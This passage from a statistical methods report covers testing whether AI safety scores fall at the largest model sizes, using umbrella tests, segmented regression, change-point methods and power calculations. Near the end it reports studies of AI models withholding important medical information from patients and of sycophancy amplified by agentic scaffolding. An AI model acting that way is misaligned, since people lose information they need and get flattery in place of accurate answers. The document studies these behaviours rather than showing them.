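| 70, 78, 84, 88, 92, 89 | 11 of 11 pairs, p = 0.007 | Model 5, p = 0.03 |
| 70, 78, 84, 88, 92, 95 | 10 of 11 pairs, p = 0.03 | Model 6, p = 0.003 |

All four results are significant, including the two for the ladder that rises steadily. When the test estimates the peak, that ladder has a smaller p-value than the one with a fall. Its estimated peak is the largest model, so every pair lies on the rising side and the test becomes an ordinary test for an upward trend. Training each size several times would not help, because more data would only make it clearer that the sizes differ.

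To test the fall itself, the tester would have to use only the scores from the peak onward. With the peak fixed in advance at model 5, that leaves one comparison, between models 5 and 6. If the two models were equally safe, model 6 would score lower half the time, so the p-value could not be below 0.5.

Even for its intended purpose, an umbrella test gets most of its advantage from having the correct peak specified in advance. Chen and Wolfe simulated studies testing whether any dose was better than an untreated control, with three to five doses and five observations in each group. Their test had excellent power when they gave it the correct peak. When they estimated the peak with Mack and Wolfe's method and the groups were the same size, the test was equivalent to a standard one that assumes no pattern.

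### The Simpson-Margolin procedure

Simpson and Margolin (1986), in *Recursive Nonparametric Testing for Dose-Response Relationships Subject to Downturns at High-Doses*, wanted to test whether a response increases with dose when a downturn at high doses might hide the increase. The usual test for an increase, the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, counts the pairs of observations in which the higher dose has the higher response. In the dye data, 55 of the 135 pairs meet this condition, fewer than the 67.5 expected by chance. The test therefore detects no increase, although the average response nearly triples between no dye and a dose of 333. Simpson and Margolin (1990), in *Nonparametric Testing for Dose-Response Curves Subject to Downturns*, confirmed mathematically that the test is not robust to downturns.

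Their remedy is to discard high doses that seem to be past the peak. In the version that Chen and Wolfe describe, the tester starts with the highest dose and compares its observations with those at all lower doses. If the highest dose has the higher observation in at least half of the comparisons, the tester keeps it. Otherwise, the tester drops it and repeats the comparison with the next dose down. The tester then looks for an increase among the doses up to and including the one kept.

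In the dye data, the procedure drops the doses 10,000 and 3,333 and keeps 1,000. Among the remaining four doses, 44 of 54 pairs are in rising order, compared with 27 expected by chance, so the increase is now visible. Because the procedure uses the same data to choose which doses to keep, the significance threshold has to allow for that choice.

The procedure removes a downturn as a nuisance before testing for a rise, which is nearly the opposite of what a developer needs. Dropping a dose is also not statistically significant evidence that the response has fallen, because a dose can narrowly fail the half-way rule by chance.

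In the example ladder, the procedure would keep model 6, because its score of 89 is higher than the scores of four of the five smaller models, well over half. It would then report that safety rises with size. A fall has to undo much of the earlier climb before the procedure drops a model. Model 6 would have to score below 84, so that at least three smaller models were safer. A developer might still use the procedure to confirm that safety improved over the smaller models in a ladder that ends in a steep drop, but that is usually obvious from the scores.

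### Three plates per dose and one model per size

Like the example ladder, the dye experiment has six levels on a roughly logarithmic scale and a peak somewhere before the top. But the laboratory repeated each dose on three plates, so the scatter among plates at the same dose measures the noise directly, whatever the shape of the curve. The pooled standard deviation across the six doses is 12.5 colonies, with 12 degrees of freedom. The drop from 67 colonies at a dose of 1,000 to 23 at 10,000 is therefore about 4.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real downturn.

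A ladder with one model per size has no such repeats, and the quadratic had its three degrees of freedom only under the assumption that the true trend was quadratic.

The plates also show that a single measurement per level can mislead. At a dose of 333, the three counts were 98, 78 and 50. A laboratory with one plate per dose could have recorded 60, 50 and 82 at doses of 100, 333 and 1,000, which is a fall and then a rise in the middle of a smooth hump. The standard deviation was 24 colonies at 333 but 2 at 10,000, so a noise estimate from one level may be wrong for another.

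A second training run at the same size is equivalent to a second plate, whereas adding prompts is more like recounting the colonies on one plate.

Toxicologists also repeat the whole experiment. *Test of Homogeneity for Umbrella Alternatives* describes three replicate Ames tests of Acid Red 114, with a peak between the third and fourth dose levels. Chen and Wolfe analysed the third replicate separately and estimated the peak at a dose of 1,000, with a fall on both sides. They also had a reason to expect a downturn before seeing any counts, since bacteria killed by a high dose can't mutate. AI developers can cheaply rerun test prompts, but repeating the whole experiment means training the model again, which costs far more than a new plate. The largest models, where a reversal would first appear, are the most expensive to retrain.

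## Change-point methods: locating where the trend turns

An umbrella test works best when the tester can specify the peak in advance, but a developer rarely can. Change-point methods use the data to estimate where the trend turns, and the more careful ones adjust for the location being estimated rather than fixed in advance. Statisticians developed most of these methods for series of dozens to thousands of measurements, so a size ladder provides little data for them.

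### Two lines that meet

Segmented regression fits two straight lines that join at an unknown point, called the break:

score = a + bx + d × max(0, x − ψ)

Here x is a model's position in the ladder and ψ (psi) is the break. The slope is b before the break and b + d after it, so in a reversal b is positive and b + d is negative. The two lines have to meet at the break, unlike those in the two-lines test, which can start at different heights.

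If the break is known, ordinary regression finds the other three numbers. A computer therefore tries many positions for the break and keeps the one with the smallest total squared misfit. For the example ladder, the search gives these results:

| Break lies between models | Best position | Squared misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | any | 26.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.90 | 14.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.67 | 8.8 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.67 | 4.0 |
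| 5 and 6 | any | 7.6 |

The best fit rises by 6 points per step up to position 4.67 and then falls by 3 points per step. That puts the peak at about 160 times the size of the smallest model. The quadratic curve put the peak at position 5.3, which corresponds to a model more than twice as large. Every turning point between models 5 and 6 fits equally well, because the second line only has to pass through model 6 and can be as steep as needed.

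The model has four parameters (a, b, d and ψ), so six scores leave two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, and four scores leave none. In the best fit, the second line passes exactly through the scores of models 5 and 6, so the evidence that it slopes down is as weak as in the two-lines test.

### Correcting for the search

An F-test tests whether a second line improves the fit by more than noise would, by comparing the misfit that line removes with the misfit that remains. In the example, adding the second line reduces the misfit from 51.5 to 4.0. If the developer had fixed the break at 4.67 before seeing the scores, F would be 36 and the p-value about 0.009.

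That p-value is too small because the search picked the break that makes F large. Counting the break as one more parameter raises the p-value to 0.08, but this isn't valid either. If the true trend is a single straight line, there is no break to estimate, so the usual theory for counting parameters fails.

The standard remedy is to calculate F at every allowed break and compare the largest value with how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives the thresholds. When one parameter may change, the 5 percent threshold is 3.79 for a break fixed at the midpoint of the data, 8.68 if the search covers the middle 70 percent, and 9.71 if it covers the middle 90 percent.

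These thresholds hold for large samples. Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks* that the classic test needs many observations on both sides of the break, even when the break is fixed in advance. Restricting the search to the middle 70 percent of the sample keeps the break away from the ends, where one side has too little data. With six models, the 15 percent left out at each end is 0.9 of a model, which rounds to one under the rule D'Angelo (2024) describes in *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies*. The restriction would therefore not exclude any break between two models.

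Small samples need higher thresholds. D'Angelo reproduces thresholds for the largest t-statistic across possible break points when testing for a jump in the average of normally distributed data, starting at ten observations. With ten observations, the 5 percent threshold is 3.66, compared with 2.31 for a break chosen in advance.

Thresholds for a jump don't apply directly to two lines that meet. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, simulates the right ones in four steps:

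1. Fit a single straight line and record the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number from a standard normal distribution to create artificial data with no break.
3. Search the artificial data for the best break and calculate F.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the artificial F is at least as large as the real one.

Hansen applied this method to the claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes a certain level, using 218 years of data from the United States. In the best fit, growth rose slightly until debt reached 44 percent of national income, then fell as debt increased further. The test statistic was 5.66, which would have given a p-value of about 0.02 if the break point had been known in advance, but the simulation gave 0.15. Hansen estimated that the test, run at the 10 percent significance level, had about a 70 percent chance of detecting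 a change in slope of the size observed. A ladder of six models would supply only six residuals for the simulation.

Muggeo's score test avoids searching for the break. It averages the shapes of bends at many possible breaks and tests whether the average explains variation that a straight line doesn't. Because the test doesn't use the data to choose a break, its statistic follows a standard distribution, which Muggeo's documentation for *pscore.test* specifies as a t-distribution for ordinary regression.

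D'Angelo simulated this test on series of 20 to 50 observations to see how well it detects a jump in the average. Its false alarm rate stayed near 5 percent. For the largest jump in normally distributed data, its power was 43 percent with 20 observations and 81 percent with 50, compared with 34 and 77 percent for the largest-t test.

If the possible breaks on a size ladder are spread evenly from model 1 to model 6, the average bend is the quadratic curve (x − 1)²/10. The score test then checks the squared term of a quadratic fit, as in the test described earlier. With six scores, the result depends heavily on how the tester estimates the noise. The bend in the example ladder is 5.8 standard errors from zero when the noise is estimated from the scatter around the quadratic, but only 1.9 when it is estimated from the scatter around the straight line. Both estimates are acceptable in large samples.

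A larger problem is that these tests, like the quadratic, also respond to a score that only levels off. The invented ladder from the previous section (66, 78, 86, 90, 91 and 92) has a largest F of 93, compared with 36 for the example ladder, so the developer still has to test whether the score falls after the break.

### Testing a break that the data chose

Another group of methods adjusts the p-value to account for using the same data to find the break and to test it. *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (Hyun, Lin and colleagues, 2018) shows why this matters with measurements along a human chromosome, where a jump in the average can indicate missing or duplicated DNA. A change-point algorithm found two breaks, but a separate laboratory method confirmed only one. An ordinary t-test gave the false break a p-value of 0.0005. Two different adjustments for selection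 raised it to 0.050 and 0.027. Neither is significant once the threshold is halved to 0.025 to allow for testing two breaks.

The adjusted p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least this large, counting only data sets in which the algorithm would have picked this break. An ordinary test also counts data sets in which the algorithm would not have picked this break, and those tend to have smaller differences at this point.

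In the example ladder, suppose the developer takes the highest-scoring model, model 5, as the peak and tests the fall to model 6. The calculation holds the first four scores and the sum of the last two fixed, so only the difference between models 5 and 6 varies. Model 5 has the highest score whenever that difference is positive, which happens half the time if the two are equally safe. With prompt noise alone, the chance of a fall of 3 points or more is 0.0006, so the adjusted p-value is 0.0006 / 0.5, or 0.0012.

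The adjustment can raise the p-value much more when two models nearly tie for the peak. If model 4 had scored 91.9 instead of 88, model 5 would have been the peak only if the fall after it was at least 2.8 points. The adjusted p-value for the same 3-point fall would then be about 0.5, because almost any data that made model 5 the peak would have shown a fall of about that size.

In *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019), Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten recover some of the lost power by conditioning on less. Hyun and colleagues also condition on the order in which the algorithm found the breaks and the direction of each change, mostly to make the calculation manageable. Jewell and colleagues drop these conditions, and in one version they condition only on the break being tested. On a DNA series of 2,000 points with 38 estimated breaks, 15 breaks were significant under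 the older approach and 25 to 27 under the new ones.

These methods are also designed for long series. Jewell and colleagues assume the size of the noise is known, or there is enough data to estimate it well. They test for jumps in the average and call an extension to one leading method for changes in slope "quite challenging". *TUNE* (2024) offers a test that works with any detection algorithm, but it too checks whether there is a true change near each detected one.

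A method that looks for a jump would also miss the turn in a ladder. In the example ladder, it would find the climb instead, because the split that gives two groups with the most clearly different averages puts models 1 and 2 in one group and the other four in the second.

### Choosing the peak on half the prompts

A developer can avoid most of this mathematics by randomly splitting the prompts into two halves, using the first to locate the peak and the second to test whether the next larger model is less safe. Prompts from the same template should go into the same half, since otherwise the halves would share some of their errors.

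Suppose six models are equally safe and score about 90. If the developer uses all the prompts both to pick the peak and to test the fall, with a 5 percent threshold, prompt noise alone causes a false alarm about 17 percent of the time. If the developer picks the peak with half the prompts and tests the fall with the other half, the rate is about 4 percent. It is below 5 percent because one time in six the largest model has the highest score, so there is no fall to test.

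This makes the test less precise. Suppose the scores are 92 and 89 in both halves of the example. With 1,000 prompts per model in the second half, the p-value for the fall is 0.01. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| How the tester handles the choice of step | p, prompt noise only | p, run noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Last step, fixed in advance | 0.0006 | 0.16 |
| Adjusted for model 5 having the top score | 0.0012 | 0.31 |
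| Multiplied by five for the five steps | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| Peak chosen on one half, fall tested on the other | 0.01 | 0.17, but still too low |

With prompt noise only, multiplying by five is as easy as splitting and gives stronger evidence. Jewell and colleagues also found that splitting had less power than their own tests on long series, because only half the data was used to find the breaks. Splitting is more useful when the developer chooses the peak by a method that is hard to write down, such as looking at a plot.

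The last entry in the table is too low because both halves of the prompts test the same trained models. If model 5 happened to come out of training unusually safe, it will score well on both halves.

Run noise can cause many false alarms. Suppose again that all six sizes are equally safe on average, but now with run noise of 2 points. If the tester splits 2,000 prompts in half and allows only for prompt noise, the test finds a fall nearly half the time. Adding run noise to the variance lowers the rate to about 13 percent, which is still too high because the lucky training run influenced the choice of peak. Testing the fall on newly trained models of the same two sizes would remove the remaining error, provided the test also allowed for their run noise.

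### Watching a stream of measurements

Some change-point methods monitor measurements as they arrive and raise an alarm soon after a change. Factories have long used one called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. To watch for a fall in safety, the tester keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + (expected score − measured score)/s − 0.5)

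Here s is the standard deviation of a measurement. Ordinary noise moves the total up and down near zero, and subtracting 0.5 each time keeps it from drifting upwards. A lasting fall makes the total climb until it crosses a limit, commonly 4 or 5. With a limit of 4, false alarms occur about once every 340 measurements, and a lasting fall of one standard deviation takes about 8 measurements to detect.

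In a size ladder, the developer would probably have to detect a reversal from the first model past the peak. If the CUSUM total starts at zero, a single measurement triggers an alarm only if it is more than 4.5 standard deviations below the expected score, or more than 9 points with run noise of 2 points. CUSUM also needs an expected score, which the developer would have to guess for each new size while scores are still rising.

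Bayesian online detection tracks the probability of each possible time since the last change. Each new measurement either continues the current stretch or begins a new one, and the method weights these possibilities by how well each predicted the measurement and by an assumed chance of a change at any step. In a long stream the measurements soon outweigh that assumption, but they can't when only one model is past the peak. Raising the assumed chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 multiplies the odds of a change at that step by about 25.

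Both methods work better on checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. A single training run can supply a long series of checkpoints that are easy to test, and an early alarm would let the developer stop the run. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so their errors are related, and the tester would need a higher limit to avoid extra false alarms. A fall during training is also different from a fall as models get larger. Because all the checkpoints come from one run, even a long series includes only one sample of the random variation between runs.

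### When did AI progress speed up?

The best-known recent use of segmented regression on AI models concerns capability over time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but its regression uses only the 17 that set a new record.

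Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with the index rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Two lines scored better than one on two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better in 90 percent of the samples on one measure and about 80 percent on the other.

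The speed-up is therefore fairly well supported, but its date is uncertain. The 90 percent interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, or 17 months out of a four-year series. The analysis also didn't compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually.

Others have found the same ambiguity in the time horizons published by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete 50 percent of the time. The blog post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* found a break in March 2024, or in April 2024 when models had to succeed 80 percent of the time. It also found that a quadratic, which has no break, fits the logarithm of the time horizon much better than a straight line does.

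Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later models. Three measures showed a speed-up. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described it best, but several smooth curves did nearly as well. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks, a single straight line fit best, but that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

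The separate lines suggest that the estimated break came so early because the original fit forced its two lines to meet. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, after the end of the 90 percent interval. In the later report, they brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, and two lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the trends at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in about February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A fit with joined lines will tend to put the break near that crossing.

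The same mistake could happen in a size ladder whose larger models have a different architecture or were distilled from another model. That change would shift the scores suddenly, but segmented regression would fit a gradual turn starting at a smaller size.

Epoch AI's way of selecting models would also hide a reversal. It keeps only models that set a new record, so the resulting series can never fall. This makes sense for tracking the best available capability, but in the example ladder it would discard model 6.

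## What the tests can detect with three to eight model sizes

The methods described so far need very different numbers of models. With three to eight sizes, the small number of sizes alone limits what some methods can show, and noise between runs limits the rest.

### What the order of the scores can show

If a tester has one score for each of k model sizes, a rank test uses only the order of those scores. If all k models are equally safe, each of the k! possible orderings is equally likely (k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1).

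Some of those orderings look like a perfect reversal, with every score rising to a peak and every score falling after it. To count them, put the highest score at the peak. Each of the other k − 1 scores can go on the left or the right of it, which gives 2^(k−1) arrangements, and once the scores are on a side, only one order is allowed there. Two of these arrangements put everything on one side, which makes a straight rise or a straight fall. The chance of a perfect reversal is therefore

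(2^(k−1) − 2) / k!

If the tester names the peak in advance, fewer orderings qualify. Brion (2007), in *Nonparametric Tests of Hypotheses for Umbrella Alternatives*, shows that the number for a peak at position p is the number of ways to choose p − 1 scores out of k − 1. If scores fall only at the last step, k − 1 orderings qualify.

| Sizes | Possible orderings | Perfect reversals | Chance, peak unknown | Chance, fall at the last step only |
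|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 120 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 720 | 30 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 62 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 126 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

With three or four model sizes, even a perfect rise and fall occurs by chance too often to be significant at the 5 percent level. Five sizes are enough only if the developer has specified in advance which size is the peak, and six are enough either way.

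Even these figures are too favorable, because they assume that size has no effect. If the true scores climb steeply and the two largest models are equally safe, the measured scores will rise at every step and then fall at the last one half the time by chance, however many sizes are tested. With only one score per model, the order of the scores can therefore never give significant evidence of a fall at the last step.

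Repeated training runs remove this limit. With two runs at each of the two largest sizes, the most extreme result is that both larger models score below both smaller ones. If size made no difference, this would happen 1 time in 6. With three runs at each size, the equivalent result would happen 1 time in 20, which just meets the 5 percent threshold. If run noise is 2 points, each run gets its own 2,000 prompts, and the true fall is 3 points, all three larger models will score below all three smaller ones about 41 percent of the time. An ordinary comparison of averages with known noise would detect the fall 54 percent of the time.

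Published thresholds for rank tests also assume more than one observation per group. O'Reilly's *Selected critical values for the null distribution of the peak-unknown Mack–Wolfe statistic* starts at three observations per group for three groups and two per group for four or more. A tester with one score per model size would have to calculate the threshold separately.

### Scores left over to estimate the noise

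Tests that fit a curve use the actual scores, which carry more information than their rank order. But with fewer model sizes, these tests have fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, which raises the threshold for a significant slope.

The table gives the degrees of freedom and the threshold, in standard errors, at the 5 percent level. The thresholds are one-sided for the quadratic and the segmented line, and two-sided for the two-lines test. The parameter count for the two-lines test does not include the search for the break.

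| Sizes | Quadratic (3 parameters) | Two separate lines (4 parameters) | Segmented line (4 parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, no test | no fit | no fit |
| 4 | 1, threshold 6.31 | 0, no test | 0, no test |
| 5 | 2, threshold 2.92 | 1, threshold 12.7 | 1, threshold 6.31 |
| 6 | 3, threshold 2.35 | 2, threshold 4.30 | 2, threshold 2.92 |
| 7 | 4, threshold 2.13 | 3, threshold 3.18 | 3, threshold 2.35 |
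| 8 | 5, threshold 2.02 | 4, threshold 2.78 | 4, threshold 2.13 |

A true slope has to be well beyond the threshold for the test to detect it reliably. For 80 percent power with the quadratic, the slope at the largest model size must be about 8.2 standard errors below zero with four sizes, 4.0 with five, 3.3 with six and 2.9 with eight. Most of this improvement comes from adding the fifth and sixth models. If the developer knew the noise from other evidence, 2.5 standard errors would be enough with any number of sizes.

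### Power to detect a 3-point fall

The simplest test compares the last two models and nothing else. Suppose the developer decided on this comparison in advance, knows the size of the noise and uses a one-sided threshold of 5 percent. The power is then

power = Φ(fall / s − 1.645)

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution below z.

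If the measured scores of 92 and 89 in the example ladder are right, the true fall is 3 points. With prompt noise alone, s is 0.93 and the power is Φ(1.6), or 94 percent. Run noise of 2 points at each size raises s to 2.98 and cuts the power to 26 percent, so a developer with one model per size would miss about three out of four such falls.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of run noise. It also gives the fall that the test would detect with 80 percent power, which is 2.49 times s. The last two columns show how many training runs the developer would need at each of the two sizes to detect a 3-point fall with the same power.

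| Run noise (points) | Power, one run per size | Fall detectable with 80% power (points) | Runs per size, same 2,000 prompts | Runs per size, unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 26% | 7.4 | 14 | 6 |
| 3.4 | 15% | 12.2 | 39 | 16 |

The column for the same 2,000 prompts is a worst case. It assumes that the error from the choice of prompts is the same in every run of a size, so averaging over runs doesn't reduce it, and that the two sizes share none of this error. If every run got 2,000 new prompts, 7 runs per size would be enough at run noise of 2 points. Using one set of prompts for all the models would also need fewer than 14 runs per size, because part of the error is common to both sizes and cancels in the difference between them.

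Even six or seven runs may cost more than they are worth. The cost of training is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text. A seventh model four times the size of the sixth would therefore cost four times as much to train if the developer used the same amount of text, and sixteen times as much if the text grew in proportion to the model.

Chang and colleagues, whose models gave the 3.4-point figure, calculate that averaging three base models, each with one round of safety training, lowers the error to 1.99 points. That would bring the power back to 26 percent, the same as a single run per size when run noise is 2 points. Repeating only the safety training is much cheaper, but even unlimited repeats would leave the 2.7 points of variation between pretraining runs and raise the power only from 15 to 19 percent.

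Run noise could well be lower for models that score around 90. Under the log-odds assumption used earlier, which gives the more favourable reading of the best available measurement, it is about 1.0 point at model 5 and 1.4 points at model 6. Even then, a test with a single run per size has a 46 percent chance of detecting the example's fall. The smallest fall it can detect with 80 percent power is 4.8 points.

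Using more prompts adds little power when there is run noise. With run noise of 2 points, power is 23 percent with 520 prompts, 26 percent with 2,000 and 28 percent with an unlimited number. Without run noise, power would be 50 percent with 520 prompts.

Half of the public test sets that Kaur found too small for a harm rate of 1 percent have enough prompts to detect a halving from 8 percent, the rate for model 5. Kaur also points out that comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate, so a test set can be large enough for approving a model but too small to show a trend.

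### Why a longer ladder may not help

Testing eight model sizes is no better than testing four for detecting a fall at the last step. A comparison fixed in advance uses only the last two models, so its power doesn't depend on the number of sizes. If the tester would have reacted to a fall at any step, the threshold has to become stricter with each extra size.

The table shows the power of two tests to detect a 3-point fall at the last step, assuming a steep climb before it. One test divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of steps, and the other is the isotonic regression test with its usual mixture distribution.

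| Sizes | Any step, prompt noise only | Any step, run noise of 2 points | Isotonic test, prompt noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 17% | 86% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 11% | 68% |
| 6 | 82% | 9% | 59% |
| 7 | 80% | 8% | 50% |
| 8 | 79% | 7% | 42% |

The isotonic test, which checks for falls anywhere on the ladder, loses half its power as the number of model sizes rises from three to eight. Adding three small models at the bottom of the ladder therefore makes the test worse at detecting a fall at the top.

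Testing more sizes beyond the peak makes a reversal easier to detect. Suppose safety falls by 3 points at each step after the peak, run noise is 2 points, and the tester has decided to compare the peak with the largest model. The power is 26 percent one step past the peak, 64 percent after two steps, and 91 percent after three. By the third step, the developer in the example has trained a model 64 times the size of the safest one.

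### The tests compared

No published study seems to have compared these tests on a series of increasing model sizes. The first group of rows below gives the calculated power to detect the example's fall at the last of six sizes, with one model per size. The other rows give published results for similar problems. Those studies use different effects and much more data, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

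| Test | What it has to detect | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step, fixed in advance | 3-point fall, 6 scores | 94% without run noise, 26% with 2 points | Calculated |
| Isotonic regression, threshold set by the number of levels | Same | 90%, about 15% | Calculated |
| Any step, threshold divided by five | Same | 82%, 9% | Calculated |
| Isotonic regression, mixture distribution | Same | 59%, 2 to 3% | Calculated |
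| Lind and Mehlum's test on a quadratic | Same | 10 to 15% in both cases | Calculated, approximate |
| Two lines, noise estimated from the lower line | Same | Under 10% in both cases | Calculated, approximate |
| Rank test of the last step | Same | 0% in both cases | Calculated |
| Umbrella rank test, peak known | Rise and fall of 1 standard deviation, 5 groups | 34%, 52% or 81% with 3, 5 or 10 observations per group | Published, Brion |
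| Muggeo's score test | Jump in the average, 20 observations | 43% | Published, D'Angelo |
| Two joined lines, simulated threshold | Change in slope, 218 years of data | About 70%, at a 10% false alarm rate | Published, Hansen |
| Bayesian monotonicity tests | Shallow dip in a rising line, 100 points | 47 to 92% | Published, Scott and colleagues |
| Tests of Baraud and of Akakpo and colleagues | Same dip, 100 points | 1% and 4% | Published, Scott and colleagues |

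Knowing which step to test improves detection more than any refinement of method. The test in the top row is the crudest in the table but the most powerful, because the developer specifies the step and supplies a noise estimate from outside the data being tested. The quadratic test does poorly even without run noise, because its noise estimate includes the error from the quadratic's poor fit.

Simulations of the umbrella test in Brion show how much data a rank test needs even for an easier question. They used five groups with true averages of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 standard deviations, and 10,000 simulated data sets for each number of observations. If one standard deviation is 2.1 points of safety score, the average rises by 2.1 points over two steps and then falls by the same amount over the next two. The test detected this pattern 34 percent of the time with 15 models, or three runs at each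 size, and 81 percent of the time with 50 models. As with the Mack-Wolfe test, a detection would not have shown that the score fell.

These figures also depend on specifying the right peak. When the test assumed a peak one group too early, its power with three observations per group dropped from 34 to 18 percent. Estimating the peak from the data was not a reliable solution. The two versions of the method picked the right group 41 and 43 percent of the time with three observations per group, and 70 and 74 percent of the time with ten.

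Chen and Wolfe found that the method for estimating the peak also matters. The version based on Simpson and Margolin's procedure did better than the Mack-Wolfe version when the peak was near the highest dose, but did poorly when the peak was far below it. A reversal that has only just begun would favour the Simpson-Margolin version, because the peak would be near the largest model size, although neither version tests for a fall.

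Vanbrabant, Van De Schoot and Rosseel (2015), in *Constrained statistical inference*, most clearly show the contrast between testing for a trend and testing for a break in it. They simulated experiments with three to eight groups to find how many observations give 80 percent power when the researcher predicts the order of the averages. For six groups and a medium effect, the researcher needs 36 observations per group with no prediction and 20 with a complete one. A medium effect means that the true averages vary by a quarter as much as the observations within a group.

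By the same measure, the climb in the example ladder is about 14 times a medium effect, even with run noise of 2 points, so trend tests find it easily with one model per size. Vanbrabant and colleagues also moved the two middle averages of a four-group experiment out of order and found that the trend test's power hardly changed, because it depends mostly on the first and last averages. They used a separate test, equivalent to the isotonic one, to detect the violation of the expected order, and its power depended on having more observations.

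Tests designed for smooth curves have been tried on fewer than the 100 points in the table, but never on as few as eight. In *A Strategy to Model Nonmonotonic Dose-Response Curve and Estimate IC50*, Zhang, Holden-Wiltse and colleagues (2013) studied a test by Hall and Heckman that estimates the slope over many short intervals and checks whether any is clearly negative. They used curves modelled on an HIV drug that, at low doses, helps some resistant strains of the virus multiply. With 20 points and little noise, the test detected every dip they tried. With five times as much noise, the average p-values for the two shallowest dips were 0.08 and 0.11. At 50 points, the averages were below 0.05 for all four dips. They reported average p-values rather than power and did not determine a minimum sample size.

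### Five models ranked by safety training

A study of only a few models can establish little, even if it tests each one carefully. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), for example, collected 3,600 responses from six AI models to 60 medical scenarios. Some scenarios came in pairs that presented the same case, once as a question from a patient and once as a consultation from a doctor. For each model, Gringras scored the harm from leaving out important information on a scale from 0 to 4, and measured how much higher the score was when the patient was asking.

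Before the main test, Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training they appeared to have had, and predicted that the gap between patient and doctor would be larger for higher-ranked models. The planned analysis left out one model because many of its responses were empty, so the test had five data points.

The rank correlation was 0.10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.475. Gringras notes that a significant result would have needed a correlation above 0.90. The threshold is this high because five models have only 120 possible orderings. The perfect ordering gives a correlation of 1, and the four with one pair of neighbours swapped give exactly 0.90. The probability of getting one of these five by chance is 5/120, or 0.042. Any lower correlation has a p-value above 0.05.

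The result is not evidence against the prediction either. Gringras also tested whether the correlation was within 0.30 of zero, which would be close enough to ignore, and could not show that it was (p = 0.38). The 90 percent interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, which includes both a strong decline and a strong increase.

The five gaps also follow the pattern a developer would worry about. From the least safety training to the most, they were 0.38, 0.37, 0.18, 0.31 and 0.65, so the models treated patients and doctors more equally at each step up to the third model and less equally at each step after it. By the formula above, five models would produce an unbroken fall and rise like this by chance 12 percent of the time. The pattern also depends on which model does the scoring. These gaps are based on scores from Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the last model in the ranking. When a Gemini model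 did the scoring instead, the gap for Claude Opus shrank to 0.06 and the gap for the first model, Llama 4 Maverick, grew to 0.83.

Six models are hardly better. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.85 to 0.70, and calls the result inconclusive. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 percent power would take about 29 models. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20, but by the same kind of calculation, 15 to 20 models would give only about 48 to 62 percent power.

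### Canale's measurements of the effort to make models safe

Canale's October 2026 study is the most careful attempt so far to measure how a safety property changes across a series of model sizes. It measures the effort, such as extra training computation, needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety target, rather than a safety score. Canale assumes that this effort is proportional to N^α, where N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model.

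On logarithmic axes this relationship is a straight line with slope α. Canale gives a formula for how precisely a ladder can measure the slope. For m evenly spaced sizes covering R factors of ten, the 95 percent interval extends on either side by

t × σ / √S, where S = (R ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / [12(m − 1)]

Here σ is the scatter of the logarithm of effort around the line, and t is the two-sided threshold with m − 2 degrees of freedom. The result is 0.87σ for five sizes spanning a factor of 100, 0.63σ for seven sizes over the same range, and 0.52σ for eight sizes spanning a factor of about 160. To measure the exponent to within 0.1, the developer must know the effort at each size to within 11 to 19 percent.

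The formula also works for a safety score. If the scores in the example ladder scattered by 2.1 points around a straight line, the formula would give the average slope to within 2.3 points per tenfold growth in size. The average slope is 6.7, so the overall improvement is clear. The last local slope is −5.0, but it depends on only two models, so its 95 percent interval extends 9.7 points either way, even if the developer knows the size of the noise. That interval includes zero, so the developer can't tell from these scores whether safety declined at the last step.

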